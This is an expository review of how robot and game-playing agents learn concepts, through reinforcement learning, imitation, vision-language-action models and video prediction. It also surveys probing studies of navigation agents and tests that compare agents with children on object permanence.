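To train the cup robot by trial and error, an engineer usually starts with a simulator, because a real arm is slow, breaks things and needs someone to put the cups back. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, describe simulators such as MuJoCo and Gazebo as explicit models of the physical world that let robots practise without the cost and risk of real experiments.

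Training starts from a network with random weights. The simulator lists the shape, mass and friction of each body, such as the arm, the table and each cup. At every step the network outputs motor commands, and the simulator works out the forces, moves the bodies and draws a new camera image. A short program awards a point if a cup's coordinates are on the shelf. Once the network works in simulation, the engineer copies it to a real arm. Simulated friction never exactly matches real friction, so engineers often vary friction, mass and lighting at random during training, hoping that the real kitchen will fall within the range.

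This method needs no human text or demonstrations, but people supply the list of bodies. A simulated cup moves as a unit because a programmer entered it as one. If the network receives the coordinates of each body, the programmer has already divided the scene into objects. A network that receives only images has to find the division itself. That is a fair test for solid cups, because real cups also move as units, but it is less fair for spilt coffee or dough, where it is not obvious what counts as one thing and the programmer had to choose.

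The reward also includes human concepts, though sometimes very few. A reward of one point for each cup on the shelf distinguishes only between cups that are on the shelf and cups that aren't. If the engineer adds points for moving the gripper close to a handle, so that the robot learns faster, the reward also includes her idea that handles matter.

A robot can practise in the real world instead of a simulator, but this can take many attempts. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot learning, the QT-Opt system learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real grasps. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a game-playing agent, reports that early agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had trained in, which led researchers to adopt networks pretrained on images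 and text.

### Reinforcement learning inside a learned world model

The Dreamer agents need less practice in their environment because they learn their own simulator of it. The agent acts for a while and stores the images, actions and rewards. A network compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and action. The policy then practises inside this model. It starts from a stored moment and chooses an action, the model predicts what would follow, and the policy chooses again. After many of these sequences, the improved policy returns to the real environment, or the original simulator, to collect more data.

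*IPR-1*, a paper on another game-playing agent, reports that one configuration of DreamerV3 could solve over 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated control problems and Minecraft. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data for Dreamer and the related robot system DayDreamer as video and actions, with no language.

Finding a world model in a Dreamer agent would prove little, because its designers gave it the parts for one. But they did not specify how the agent's internal code describes the world. The code could represent each cup separately or the whole arrangement together, as with the two robots that make the same predictions but have different concepts. Dreamer agents are therefore useful mainly for testing the premise about shared summaries.

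Most of these tasks still take place in worlds that people designed. Minecraft is an extreme case, since its landscape is made of blocks and the game already keeps a count of each kind of item a player carries.

### Imitation of human demonstrations

To collect data for imitation learning, a person usually steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the motor commands.

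A demonstration contains far more information from a person than a reward does. A 200-second demonstration of folding a shirt contains 10,000 commands at 50 per second, a common rate for current robots, while an attempt under reinforcement learning may receive a single signal for success or failure. The commands reflect what the person pays attention to. Someone who carries full mugs slowly and empty ones quickly teaches the robot to treat the two differently, even if the robot has never spilt anything.

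Demonstrations also lack much of what makes acting informative. A demonstrator moves in response to what she sees and wants, whereas the useful flicks of the light switch were random. The learner does not choose her movements or try anything to find out what happens. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also note in *π\*0.6* that a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and that its errors compound because a small slip can take the arm into a position that no demonstration covered.

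Imitation is still the usual starting point. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an announcement by a US robotics company, describes work with partners whose machines include a wheel loader and a two-armed robot that finishes its own parts. Developers follow much the same procedure for each machine. They collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what data to collect next. The robot's mistakes therefore affect what it learns only after a person has interpreted them.

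### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model usually begins as a network pretrained on images and text, which engineers then train to control a robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) took their starting values from Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Another 860 million belong to a smaller network that produces the movements. The system uses camera images, joint positions and an instruction to plan 50 commands, or one second of movement on most of the robots. It carries out the first 15 or 25 before it plans again.

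The model's training data includes demonstrations on many robots, first-person video of people doing tasks, questions about images from the web, plain text, and attempts by earlier models, including failed ones. People score the quality of an episode from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and the model receives these labels as part of its input. It learns to reproduce the recorded movements given the labels, so it learns what both good and poor attempts look like. When the robot is working, the operators always request a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

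A separate image generator produces pictures of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards, and the robot tries to make the scene match them. Ai and colleagues state that this generator acquires "semantic and physical concepts" from web data and human video, which transfer to the robot through the pictures. They call it a world model, but it receives an instruction instead of a motor command, so it predicts what success would look like rather than the effect of a particular push.

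The pictures helped when the robot was told, for example, to pick up an object used for eating soup. A robot that has never eaten could not have learned the connection between spoons and soup from its own needs, so that connection must have come from people.

Even the developers find it hard to tell where a particular ability came from. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it step by step. The team found only two episodes in its data of a robot closing an air fryer, and some material from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the public recordings show an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Physical Intelligence concedes that it can hardly determine which tasks are new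 in so large a dataset. Tracing the origin of a robot's concept of a cup would be harder still, because cups are far more common than air fryers.

### Reinforcement learning added late, on real robots

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 learns from its own attempts, but only after pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It starts from Gemma 3, a vision-language model. Amin and colleagues then train it on demonstrations of the target task and let it try the task on real robots. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

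Every step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty at the end. A second network, called a value function, learns to predict the total still to come. For an attempt that is going well, this is roughly minus the number of steps left. The method then judges an action by its advantage:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value now

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt has 500 steps to go, and 50 steps later predicts 400. The advantage is −50 − 400 + 500 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If it drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 600 instead, the advantage is −50 − 600 + 500 = −150. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative", except that human corrections are always labeled "positive". Engineers train the policy on all the actions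 with their labels, then run it with the label set to "positive".

For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The number of items folded per hour rose by 50% overall. For box assembly, the robots made 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round, and the number of boxes assembled per hour doubled after the second round.

The robot's own practice is a small part of its training. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, the two rounds of clothing practice took at most 33 hours. The box attempts, limited to 600 seconds each, took at most 320 hours. QT-Opt needed almost a thousand times as many grasps as π\*0.6 needed attempts at folding clothes, though learning to grasp from scratch is very different from improving an existing skill. π\*0.6 needed so few because demonstrations had already taught it most of what to do.

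Amin and colleagues also describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy, because it tries new things only through random variation in its movements and human corrections. It doesn't try actions in order to learn how cloth behaves. People also have to judge the attempts, correct them and reset the scene, so the system isn't fully autonomous.

Later work has kept this order. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to a pretrained model for precise tasks such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of π\*0.6's practice, and it performed about as well as the versions of π\*0.6 specialised for each task. One robot can therefore learn by imitating another's trial and error, which makes it still harder to tell which abilities a system learned by acting.

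### Video prediction followed by a little robot data

V-JEPA 2 first learns passively, by predicting missing parts of internet videos. It predicts a compressed code for those parts instead of their pixels, so it does not have to reproduce every detail of a carpet, for example. According to the summary in *IPR-1*, a version called V-JEPA 2-AC then adds a component, trained on a small amount of robot data, that predicts the effects of actions.

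To use the model, an engineer gives the robot a picture of the goal. The system tries out sequences of movements in the model and looks for one whose predicted code is close to the goal picture's code. This way, the robot can handle objects without further training for each task.

The video training uses no text, demonstrator's commands or rewards, so V-JEPA 2-AC avoids several of the ways human concepts enter a model. But people chose what to film, and they point cameras at things they care about and center them in the frame. As a result, the data contains many more cups than patches of bare wall. The model also learned the effects of actions from recordings, not by choosing actions and seeing the results.

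### Agents in many game worlds

SIMA 2 acts in three-dimensional video games through a keyboard and mouse, and sees only what a player would see. The SIMA Team built it on a version of Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, and trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games. Most of its game data is recorded human play.

The team mixed the recordings with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, and found this crucial for preserving abilities the model had learned from human data, such as conversation and reasoning. They tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft, which was not among the training games, to see how far it could rely on what Gemini already knew about the game, since the web has so much material about it. They also tested it in ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, partly because it was so recent.

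SIMA 2 can also practise by itself in a new world. A Gemini model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and a Gemini model scores the attempt. The agent learns from its own experience, but the tasks and scores come from models trained on human data.

For *IPR-1*, researchers collected human play from 1,000 games and had annotators tag short stretches with physical concepts, such as "gravity-driven fall" and "sliding under friction". They used these tags to build the vocabulary of actions in which the agent predicts and plans. Because people supplied these concepts, finding something like gravity in that vocabulary would not show that the agent had discovered it by playing.

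### Where human concepts enter

| Method | Learner's own trial and error | Pretraining text | Demonstrations or video from people | Rewards or goals from people | World already divided into objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch in a simulator | All of the training | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch on a real robot (QT-Opt) | Over 580,000 grasps | No | No | Yes | No |
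| Reinforcement learning in a learned world model (DreamerV3) | Real and imagined | No | No | Yes | Usually, in games and simulators |
| Imitation learning alone | None | Not necessarily | Yes | People choose the tasks | Not on real robots |
| Vision-language-action model (π0.7) | Recorded attempts by earlier models | Yes | Yes | Instructions and quality scores | No |
| Late reinforcement learning (π\*0.6) | 600 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 at boxes | Yes | Yes | Success labels and corrections | No |
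| Video prediction, then robot data (V-JEPA 2-AC) | None | No | Yes | Goal pictures | No |
| Agent in many games (SIMA 2) | Some self-directed practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly through Gemini | Yes |

### Which methods can test the argument

Reinforcement learning from scratch, with or without a learned world model, gives the cleanest test of whether interaction produces human-like concepts. The agent should start with random weights and receive camera images instead of a list of objects, and its reward should not mention the concept researchers are looking for. Suppose a robot earns points only for putting cups on a shelf, and its network learns to keep track of a cup hidden behind a cereal box. The robot learned this without being told to. The finding would be much weaker evidence if the engineer had also rewarded the robot for pointing its gripper at hidden cups.

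The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied comes close to meeting these conditions, but programmers had already divided its world into walls, boxes and targets. Most agents that can handle real kitchens and a wide range of instructions rely on pretrained networks and demonstrations. Researchers therefore have clean evidence mainly about narrow agents, while the theorem about world models concerns agents competent at many goals.

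Systems with mixed training can still help show what practice adds to concepts a robot already has. Researchers could compare the internal representations of π\*0.6 before and after its 600 attempts at folding clothes. Amin and colleagues compared only its speed and success. Any change in the representations would reflect both the practice and people's judgments of success. It would not show that practice could have produced the original concepts without human data.

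If a robot trained on human data had also practised extensively and still did not treat a hidden cup as existing, this would count against the claim that interaction is enough. A few hundred attempts at folding shirts would be too little practice to support that conclusion. Pure imitation cannot test the claim, because the learner never acts during training. V-JEPA 2-AC cannot test it either, but it can help show how much a system learns about objects without acting.

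## What has been found inside agents that learned by acting?

Among agents that learned by acting, researchers have most closely examined the internal activity of small networks in simulators. These networks were trained from random weights without human text or demonstrations, which a clean test of the argument requires. Probes have recovered headings, floor plans, doors, hidden objects and future routes from them. The strength of each result as evidence depends on what the researchers compared it with.

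### How much a network encodes before it learns

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) trained a world model on the experience of an agent that took random actions, such as turning or moving forward, in a small, empty grid room. The agent received no reward and no words, and at each step it saw a 7 × 7 patch of squares. An encoder compressed each view into 32 numbers, and a second network learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action.

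After 100,000 steps, a linear probe could read the agent's heading from these numbers with an accuracy of 0.647, compared with 0.25 for guessing among the four possible headings. A probe on an encoder with random weights scored 0.547. What the agent sees depends on which way it faces, and random weights preserve some of that information. About three quarters of the trained encoder's advantage over guessing (0.297 out of 0.397) was therefore present before training.

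Fang also used representational similarity analysis to test whether the encoder gave similar codes to nearby positions. The correlation was 0.144 after training and 0.029 for the untrained encoder. This is still a weak correlation, though Fang emphasises that it rose fivefold. A separate probe for one of the agent's two coordinates reached an average R² of 0.295, but there is no score for an untrained encoder. In one run, R² was already 0.186 after 1,000 steps.

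Fang concludes that the geometry of the physical world organises what such models learn. The main evidence is that prediction and the heading probe failed together when Fang strengthened a penalty that pushes all the codes towards the same distribution, as one would expect if both relied on geometry. However, Fang acknowledges that the penalty made the encoder produce almost the same code for every view, so a probe for anything else would have failed too.

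In a harder environment, with four rooms joined by narrow doorways, the probe's accuracy never passed 0.30. The agent had spent less than 3% of its steps outside the room where it started, and random actions teach a learner only about what it reaches.

### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

If no single observation contains a map of a building, it is harder to explain the map as something that random weights pass on from the input. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a target in simulated copies of real houses. Each agent was a cylinder 1.5 metres tall that could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. At each step the network received the target's coordinates and the agent's own position and heading, but nothing about walls. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the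 target and for reaching it.

In houses new to it, the agent reached the target in 95.1% of attempts. Its paths scored 62.9% on a measure of efficiency, where 100% means always reaching the target by the shortest path. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues wrote a program that headed straight for the target, followed any wall it hit, and was always told the better way around. It scored 46% on the same measure.

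The agent's network was recurrent, which means some of its activity carries over from one step to the next and can serve as memory. When the researchers restricted this memory to the latest observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they lengthened the memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

A linear probe of the memory detected whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy using only ten of the memory's 3,072 units. The agent had no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision when a forward step failed to move it as usual. Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% expected from guessing. Fang's result suggests that an untrained network would be a better comparison, because the agent's position is part of the input and random weights may preserve enough of that information to reveal a failed step.

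In the more persuasive experiment, the researchers let one blind agent travel from a starting point to a target, then copied its memory into a second blind agent, which had to make the same trip. The second agent did far better than it would have without the copy, and typically cut out the first agent's detours. A list of the first agent's moves would have reproduced those detours. The second agent also did better on the return trip. The researchers could also decode a fairly detailed map of the house's free space from the memory.

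This map differs from one a person might form, because the agent's memory kept what helped it reach the target and lost the detours. A person who had walked into a dead-end corridor might well remember it later, when looking for a place to put a bookcase.

Acting alone also did not produce a general ability to navigate. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in only one house, with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. Having to navigate many houses seems to have mattered as much as being able to move around. Similarly, the theorem about world models requires competence at many different goals.

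### Routes through a maze

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied an agent that moved through random mazes and saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Each maze was a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles on about 30% of the squares. Each time the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start with its memory intact, so it could find a shorter route on the next attempt.

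The researchers trained the network with an evolutionary method. In each generation, they ran 100,000 slightly altered copies of it on 200 new mazes. The copies with the shortest final routes had the most influence on the next generation. After about 8,000 generations, the agents found nearly optimal routes in a wide range of mazes.

To look for spatial information, Li and Liu turned each route into a small greyscale picture. They searched for weighted sums of the network's 128 memory units that correlated with weighted sums of the picture's pixels. The first five to ten pairs of sums had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or higher.

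The baseline is harder to interpret. The text gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but one figure's caption describes a random baseline whose correlations are strong in the first few pairs and then drop rapidly. That baseline constrained part of the network's activity to produce particular actions. A route consists of the agent's own moves, so the activity that outputs those moves is bound to match the picture to some extent. Evidence of anything beyond that match comes mainly from the later pairs, where correlations stayed high only in the trained network.

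Li and Liu also inserted activity recorded along the best route, and the most common number of steps before a run settled on a good route fell from about 250 to about 50. The number stayed near 50 when they kept only the components that matched the route pictures and randomised the rest, but returned to 250 when they randomised the matching components and kept the others.

So the agent did use this information. But the inserted activity came from a route that worked, and it could have simply supplied a sequence of moves, such as "up, up, left". The speed-up therefore does not establish Li and Liu's conclusion that the network has general concepts of direction and distance. A better test would be to edit only the pattern for "left" and see whether the agent turns left in mazes it has never entered.

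### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Rats have neurons called grid cells. Each fires whenever the animal stands at one of a set of points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. They are thought to help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network on path integration, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns of activity. The simulated arena was a square 2.2 metres across (*AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, 2023). According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), these grid-like representations improved the performance of agents trained by reinforcement learning to navigate difficult environments, and helped them take shortcuts as mammals do.

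The grid-like units may be weaker evidence that different learners reach the same summaries than their specific pattern suggests. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022) that the units depend on the modellers' choices. If researchers adjust a network until it produces lattices, the lattices are partly a result of those adjustments.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, give some support to this worry. They reproduced grid-like units in navigation networks "under a proper setting of training parameters", and also found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as a sign that the grid is an effective code for many purposes. But it also means that grid-like units alone do not show that a network has a map. Even in a network that does track its position, these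 units may not be what tracks it. A 2023 paper by Lepperød and colleagues, which *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites, attributes path integration in virtual agents to other units rather than grid cells.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, accepts that a signal in a trained network may come from many different architecture or training choices, which are hard to test exhaustively. It still argues that efficiency explains grid cells, because they are the most efficient code for path integration, even though a more irregular code is better for representing position alone. Path integration requires the system to predict its next code from its current code and an action, so it is a small world model in the full sense.

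If the review is right, rats and some networks share this code because the task and the need for efficiency favour it, as the premise about shared summaries would predict. This supports the premise, but only narrowly. Which code is most efficient depends on the constraints the theorist assumes, and a robot may not have the same constraints as a rat's brain. Two systems could also encode position in the same way without sharing a concept such as "cup".

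### Doors, keys and things out of sight

*Fast Concept Mapping* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021) looked for concepts of objects in an agent that moved through the Obstacle Tower, a video game set in a maze of rooms. The agent's reward came from another network, not from the game. That network predicted the result of each action and inferred which action had led from one view to the next. The larger its errors, the more reward the agent received. New rooms are hard to predict, so the agent learned to go through doors.

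The researchers then looked for representations of different kinds of door in the 256 units that encoded each image. For each kind, they took five labelled images, noted which pairs of units were active together, and kept the ten strongest pairs as a definition. They judged a new image to contain that kind of door if enough of those pairs were active.

For all six kinds of object tested, this worked better on the agent's code than on the code of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. It worked about as well on the agent's code as on that of a classifier trained on millions of labelled images. All three networks had the same structure up to the 256 units, and the autoencoder and classifier learned from pictures that a trained agent had collected, so the difference came from how the networks learned. How much any of them improved on an untrained network is less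 clear, because the baseline was random strings of ones and zeros. These carry no information about the picture, so an untrained network could have done better.

Keys and the doors that need them were hard to detect in the agent's internal representations. The agent had trouble picking up and using keys. Clay and colleagues suggest that it did not encode well what it had not yet learned to use, whereas a person can recognise a key without being able to open the lock.

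An earlier version of the agent did receive rewards from the game. In *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, Clay sorted that agent's activity into six clusters. One cluster contained most views of a door to the next level, but also other signs of a coming reward, such as the blue spheres that give the player more time. One unit's activity closely followed the agent's estimate of future reward and spiked when the agent went through such doors. The researchers could pick out the doors because they knew what to look for, but the agent's own grouping may have been closer to "a reward is coming" than to "door".

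*Artificial Agents Learn Flexible Visual Representations by Playing a Hiding Game* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the concepts in the cup example. In realistic simulated rooms, one agent hid an object, such as a tomato, and another looked for it. After training, the researchers showed the hiding agent an object moving either into a container or behind it. A linear classifier given the agent's memory could tell which had happened with 68.4% accuracy, even with objects, containers and rooms it had not been trained on. A classifier given only an encoding of the final image was about 55% accurate.

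The memory also helped to locate an object that was completely hidden behind something else. Accuracy was 9.9 percentage points higher than with a single image. In another test, after the seeking agent turned 180 degrees away from an object, a classifier predicted with 89.4% accuracy whether the agent had seen it.

Weihs and colleagues then checked whether the seeker acted on this information. It was more likely to turn back towards an object it had seen. The effect was statistically significant but very small for evidence of object permanence, equivalent to raising a probability from 50% to about 53.5%. The comparison with single images also shows only that the memory holds something from earlier views, which is true of any recurrent network, even one with random weights.

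### Finding the heaviest block

An agent cannot see how heavy an object is, so one that tracks weight must have learned it by acting. In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) placed an agent in front of four blocks of the same size, whose masses changed at random from one episode to the next. At each step the agent could either apply a fixed vertical force to one block or announce which block was heaviest. It received a positive reward for the right answer and a negative one for a wrong answer or running out of time.

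The agents learned to test more when the problem was harder. When one block was usually much heavier than the rest, they tended to answer as soon as they found a heavy one. When the masses were often close, they usually poked all four blocks before answering. A single agent also took longer in episodes where the two heaviest blocks were closer in mass.

In a control experiment, the researchers let each agent decide when and what to answer, but replaced its pokes with random ones. Its answers became less accurate in every condition. Random action is useful to a learner that doesn't yet know what causes what. Once it knows that poking reveals mass, it does better by choosing which block to poke.

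Denil and colleagues also built towers of five blocks and invisibly glued some of them together. The agent had to knock the tower over to find out how many separate bodies it contained, and it learned to count them almost perfectly. When the researchers slowed the simulation down relative to the agent's decisions, the agent took more steps and still answered fairly well, so it had learned to wait for the tower to fall rather than just count steps.

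The researchers did not probe the network. But the blocks' appearance revealed nothing about their masses, so an agent that answered correctly must have stored something about how they responded. In this task, a record that the third block had barely moved would be enough. People also use their concept of weight to predict how far a cushion will sink and whether a shelf will hold. To find out whether the agent had a similar concept, Denil and colleagues would have had to give it a different task in which the same masses mattered.

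### Plans for pushing boxes

Of these systems, the Sokoban agent has the strongest evidence of internal predictions. It plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. It can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent trained for 250 million steps and had no built-in component for modelling the game.

Bush and colleagues found that probes given the agent's activity predicted its future moves and pushes far better than the same kind of probe given only the board. Each probe of the agent's activity used only the activity at the square in question and had just 160 adjustable weights, too few to solve the puzzle on its own.

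Probe readings at successive moments showed the plan forming. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once. In one example, the agent's activity first indicated a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. These plans appeared during training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before it moved. Editing the plans made the agent take long routes that it would otherwise have avoided.

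The agent therefore learned what its pushes would lead to and used this. It did not have to learn what a box is, because its input listed what stood on each square. Its memory was also laid out in the same 8 × 8 grid as the board. The theorem about world models has the same limit.

### Robots that started with human data

Vision-language-action models control real robot arms, but they are also trained on human data, so a probe may detect something they did not learn by acting. If a probe on π0.7 could detect whether a spoon was inside a mug, the useful comparison would be with Gemma 3 before it learned to control a robot, tested on the same images, rather than with an untrained network.

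Interventions would not show where the concept came from either. If a researcher edited the pattern for "inside" and the arm reached into the mug instead of behind it, that would be good evidence only that the robot used the concept.

### Present, used or shared with people

| What the agent encoded | Is the information present? | Does the agent use it? | Is the structure shared with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
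| Heading and position in an empty room | Yes, but much of the heading information is there before training | Not for choosing actions, which were random | Not tested |
| Free space and collisions in a house | Yes, though the comparison for collisions was guessing | It fails without its memory, and a second agent benefits from a copy | Not tested |
| Routes through a maze | Yes, with an unclear baseline | Yes, according to interventions | Not tested |
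| Grid-like lattices | Yes, under some training choices | Disputed | Similar to neurons in rats |
| Kinds of door | Yes, with no untrained network for comparison | Not tested | People supplied the categories |
| Hidden and contained objects | Yes, compared with a single image | Very slightly, for hidden objects | Tests modelled on those for infants |
| Relative mass | Implied by correct answers | Yes | Not tested |
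| Future moves and pushes | Yes, compared with the board | Yes, according to interventions | Not tested |

The last column is the weakest. A probe for "door" starts with a human category and shows that the agent's code allows the distinction, just as someone can still pick out the cookery books in a library sorted by size. It does not show that the agent treats doors as a natural group. The direct test would compare distances in the agent's code with people's judgements of similarity, but none of these studies did that.

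### Why space is better documented than weight or support

Researchers probe for position partly because it is convenient. A simulator stores every position as exact coordinates, so the right answers for training a probe are always available. Fang chose a grid room for this reason. Relations such as "inside" and "supported by" must be defined first, since someone has to decide whether a spoon is inside a mug if half of it sticks out.

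The tasks also favour learning about space. Most of these agents only move about, and the blind agent's cylindrical body couldn't have lifted a cup. Controlling an arm is so difficult that Denil and colleagues avoided it by letting their agent apply forces to the blocks directly. The agents learned what their tasks required, and few tasks required them to track weight. A moving agent also gets evidence about its position at every step, while a cup's weight becomes apparent only when something pushes or lifts it.

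Researchers knew from neuroscience to look for grid cells, but they had no comparably precise pattern to look for in the case of support or containment. Even untrained networks pass on so much spatial information that probes for space succeed easily, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The shortage of evidence about weight and support therefore does not suggest that agents fail to learn about them. But it matters for the two-step argument, because a cup is something that holds liquid, stands on a table and takes more effort to lift when full. An agent could have an excellent map of the kitchen without representing any of these properties.

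## How do such agents compare with people on tests of physical understanding?

In one simulated arena, children aged four to seven found a hidden reward in about two thirds of trials. Most agents trained there by reinforcement learning found it in fewer than one in ten. The general-purpose robot policies of 2026 also do badly when the object they need is under a pile, in a drawer or out of sight.

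These tests measure only behaviour, so people and agents can take the same ones. But finding a hidden object requires eyesight, steering and memory as well as object permanence, so a low score alone doesn't show which of them is missing.

### An arena for animal experiments

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which researchers can give artificial agents and people versions of tests that psychologists devised for animals and infants. The player is a ball one unit wide in a square arena 40 units across. It sees the arena from its own position, and it can turn and move forwards or backwards. Touching a green sphere earns points and ends the trial, while touching a red zone ends it in failure. The player loses points over time, so wandering lowers its score. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes. The player can push boxes,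 but it has no hands to lift objects.

One object-permanence task copies an experiment that psychologists have run with infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot. The player begins frozen in place, facing three compartments with a wall in front of each. A green sphere drops into one compartment and disappears behind its wall. The player can then move, and has to climb the ramp into the compartment with the sphere. It cannot get back out of a compartment, so it gets only one choice. A player that wandered at random would pick the correct compartment at most a third of the time.

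*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs this task with control versions in which the walls are transparent or missing. The player still has to choose and climb a ramp, but it can see the sphere throughout. A player that also fails the control versions probably has trouble with ramps or steering. In a second task, the sphere falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and the control version has holes too shallow to hide it.

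A player could pass both tasks by going to where it last saw the sphere and searching from there, without expecting the sphere to exist while out of sight. A third task, based on experiments with newly hatched chicks, rules out this strategy. The sphere rolls away from the middle of the arena, and the lights go out while it is still equally far from both sides. When the lights come back on, the sphere is behind a wall at one side, and the place where the player last saw it is empty. The player has to infer the side from the sphere's path or from the layout, which may have only one wall, or only one tall enough to hide the sphere.

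The chick task has its own shortcut, going behind the largest wall. This doesn't help with the three compartments, whose walls are equally wide, or with the holes, which have no walls. A player that does well on all three tasks is therefore unlikely to be using either shortcut.

### Children aged six to ten against competition agents

The first direct comparison of agents with people in this arena used agents from a 2019 competition. Developers could train their agents with the arena's objects but didn't see the test tasks. Most agents used reinforcement learning, sometimes with hand-coded help. The developers of the winning agent, Trrrrr, rewarded it for upward motion, so it looked for ramps.

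*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the competition's tasks. There were four tasks from each of ten levels, which ranged from reaching food in an open arena to using objects as tools. The children played online at home and had twice as long as the agents for each task.

On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The best agent, ironbar, earned 49%. The two groups did about equally well on the two easiest levels, which tested moving towards food and choosing the better of two visible rewards. The children did significantly better on all the other levels. On the object-permanence level, no agent's average score reached the pass mark, but some children's did. Each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six of the children.

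This is weaker evidence about object permanence than it first seems, because no agent's average reached the pass mark on the level that tested getting around ordinary walls, either. An agent that can't reliably get around a wall will have trouble reaching a sphere behind one, whether or not it expects the sphere to be there.

The pattern of scores is better evidence of whether agents and people solve these tasks in the same way. The children's average score fell steadily from the first level to the tenth (a rank correlation of −0.82), while the agents' averages showed no significant trend. The agents' results also changed significantly when the walls and floor in a simple task were oddly coloured, although the colours did not affect where the agent had to go. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on irrelevant features of their training tasks, which the children ignored.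 Both groups did poorly at using tools.

### Younger children against PPO and Dreamer

The 2024 study tested object permanence much more thoroughly. It compared 30 children aged 4 to 7 with agents trained by two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3. PPO adjusts the policy directly, without the built-in world model that Dreamer-v3 has.

The researchers trained five agents with each method, each on a different set of tasks. Agent 1 practised only basic skills, such as climbing ramps and going around walls. Agents 2 and 3 also practised some or all of the control tasks, in which the sphere stays visible. Agents 4 and 5 practised 300 of the hidden-sphere tasks as well.

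For comparison, the study included agents that moved at random and a hand-coded agent that went towards any green sphere it saw, avoided red zones and steered around walls. The hand-coded agent had no memory, so it could find a hidden sphere only by coming across it. Voudouris and colleagues counted an agent as having object permanence only if it outperformed both the random agents and the hand-coded one.

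The table gives the percentage of trials that each player passed, with the sphere in view (the control tasks) and hidden.

| Player | Basic skills | Compartments, in view | Compartments, hidden | Holes, in view | Holes, hidden | Chick task, in view | Chick task, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Hand-coded agent | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
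| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO 3 | 37 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The task with holes gives the clearest result. When the holes were shallow, Dreamer 3 reached the sphere about as often as the children did (70% against 71%), so it could steer well enough. When the holes were deep and the sphere dropped out of sight, its success rate fell to 6%, while the children's hardly changed. The deep holes required much the same route as the shallow ones, so Dreamer 3's practice on the shallow-hole tasks during training doesn't explain the drop.

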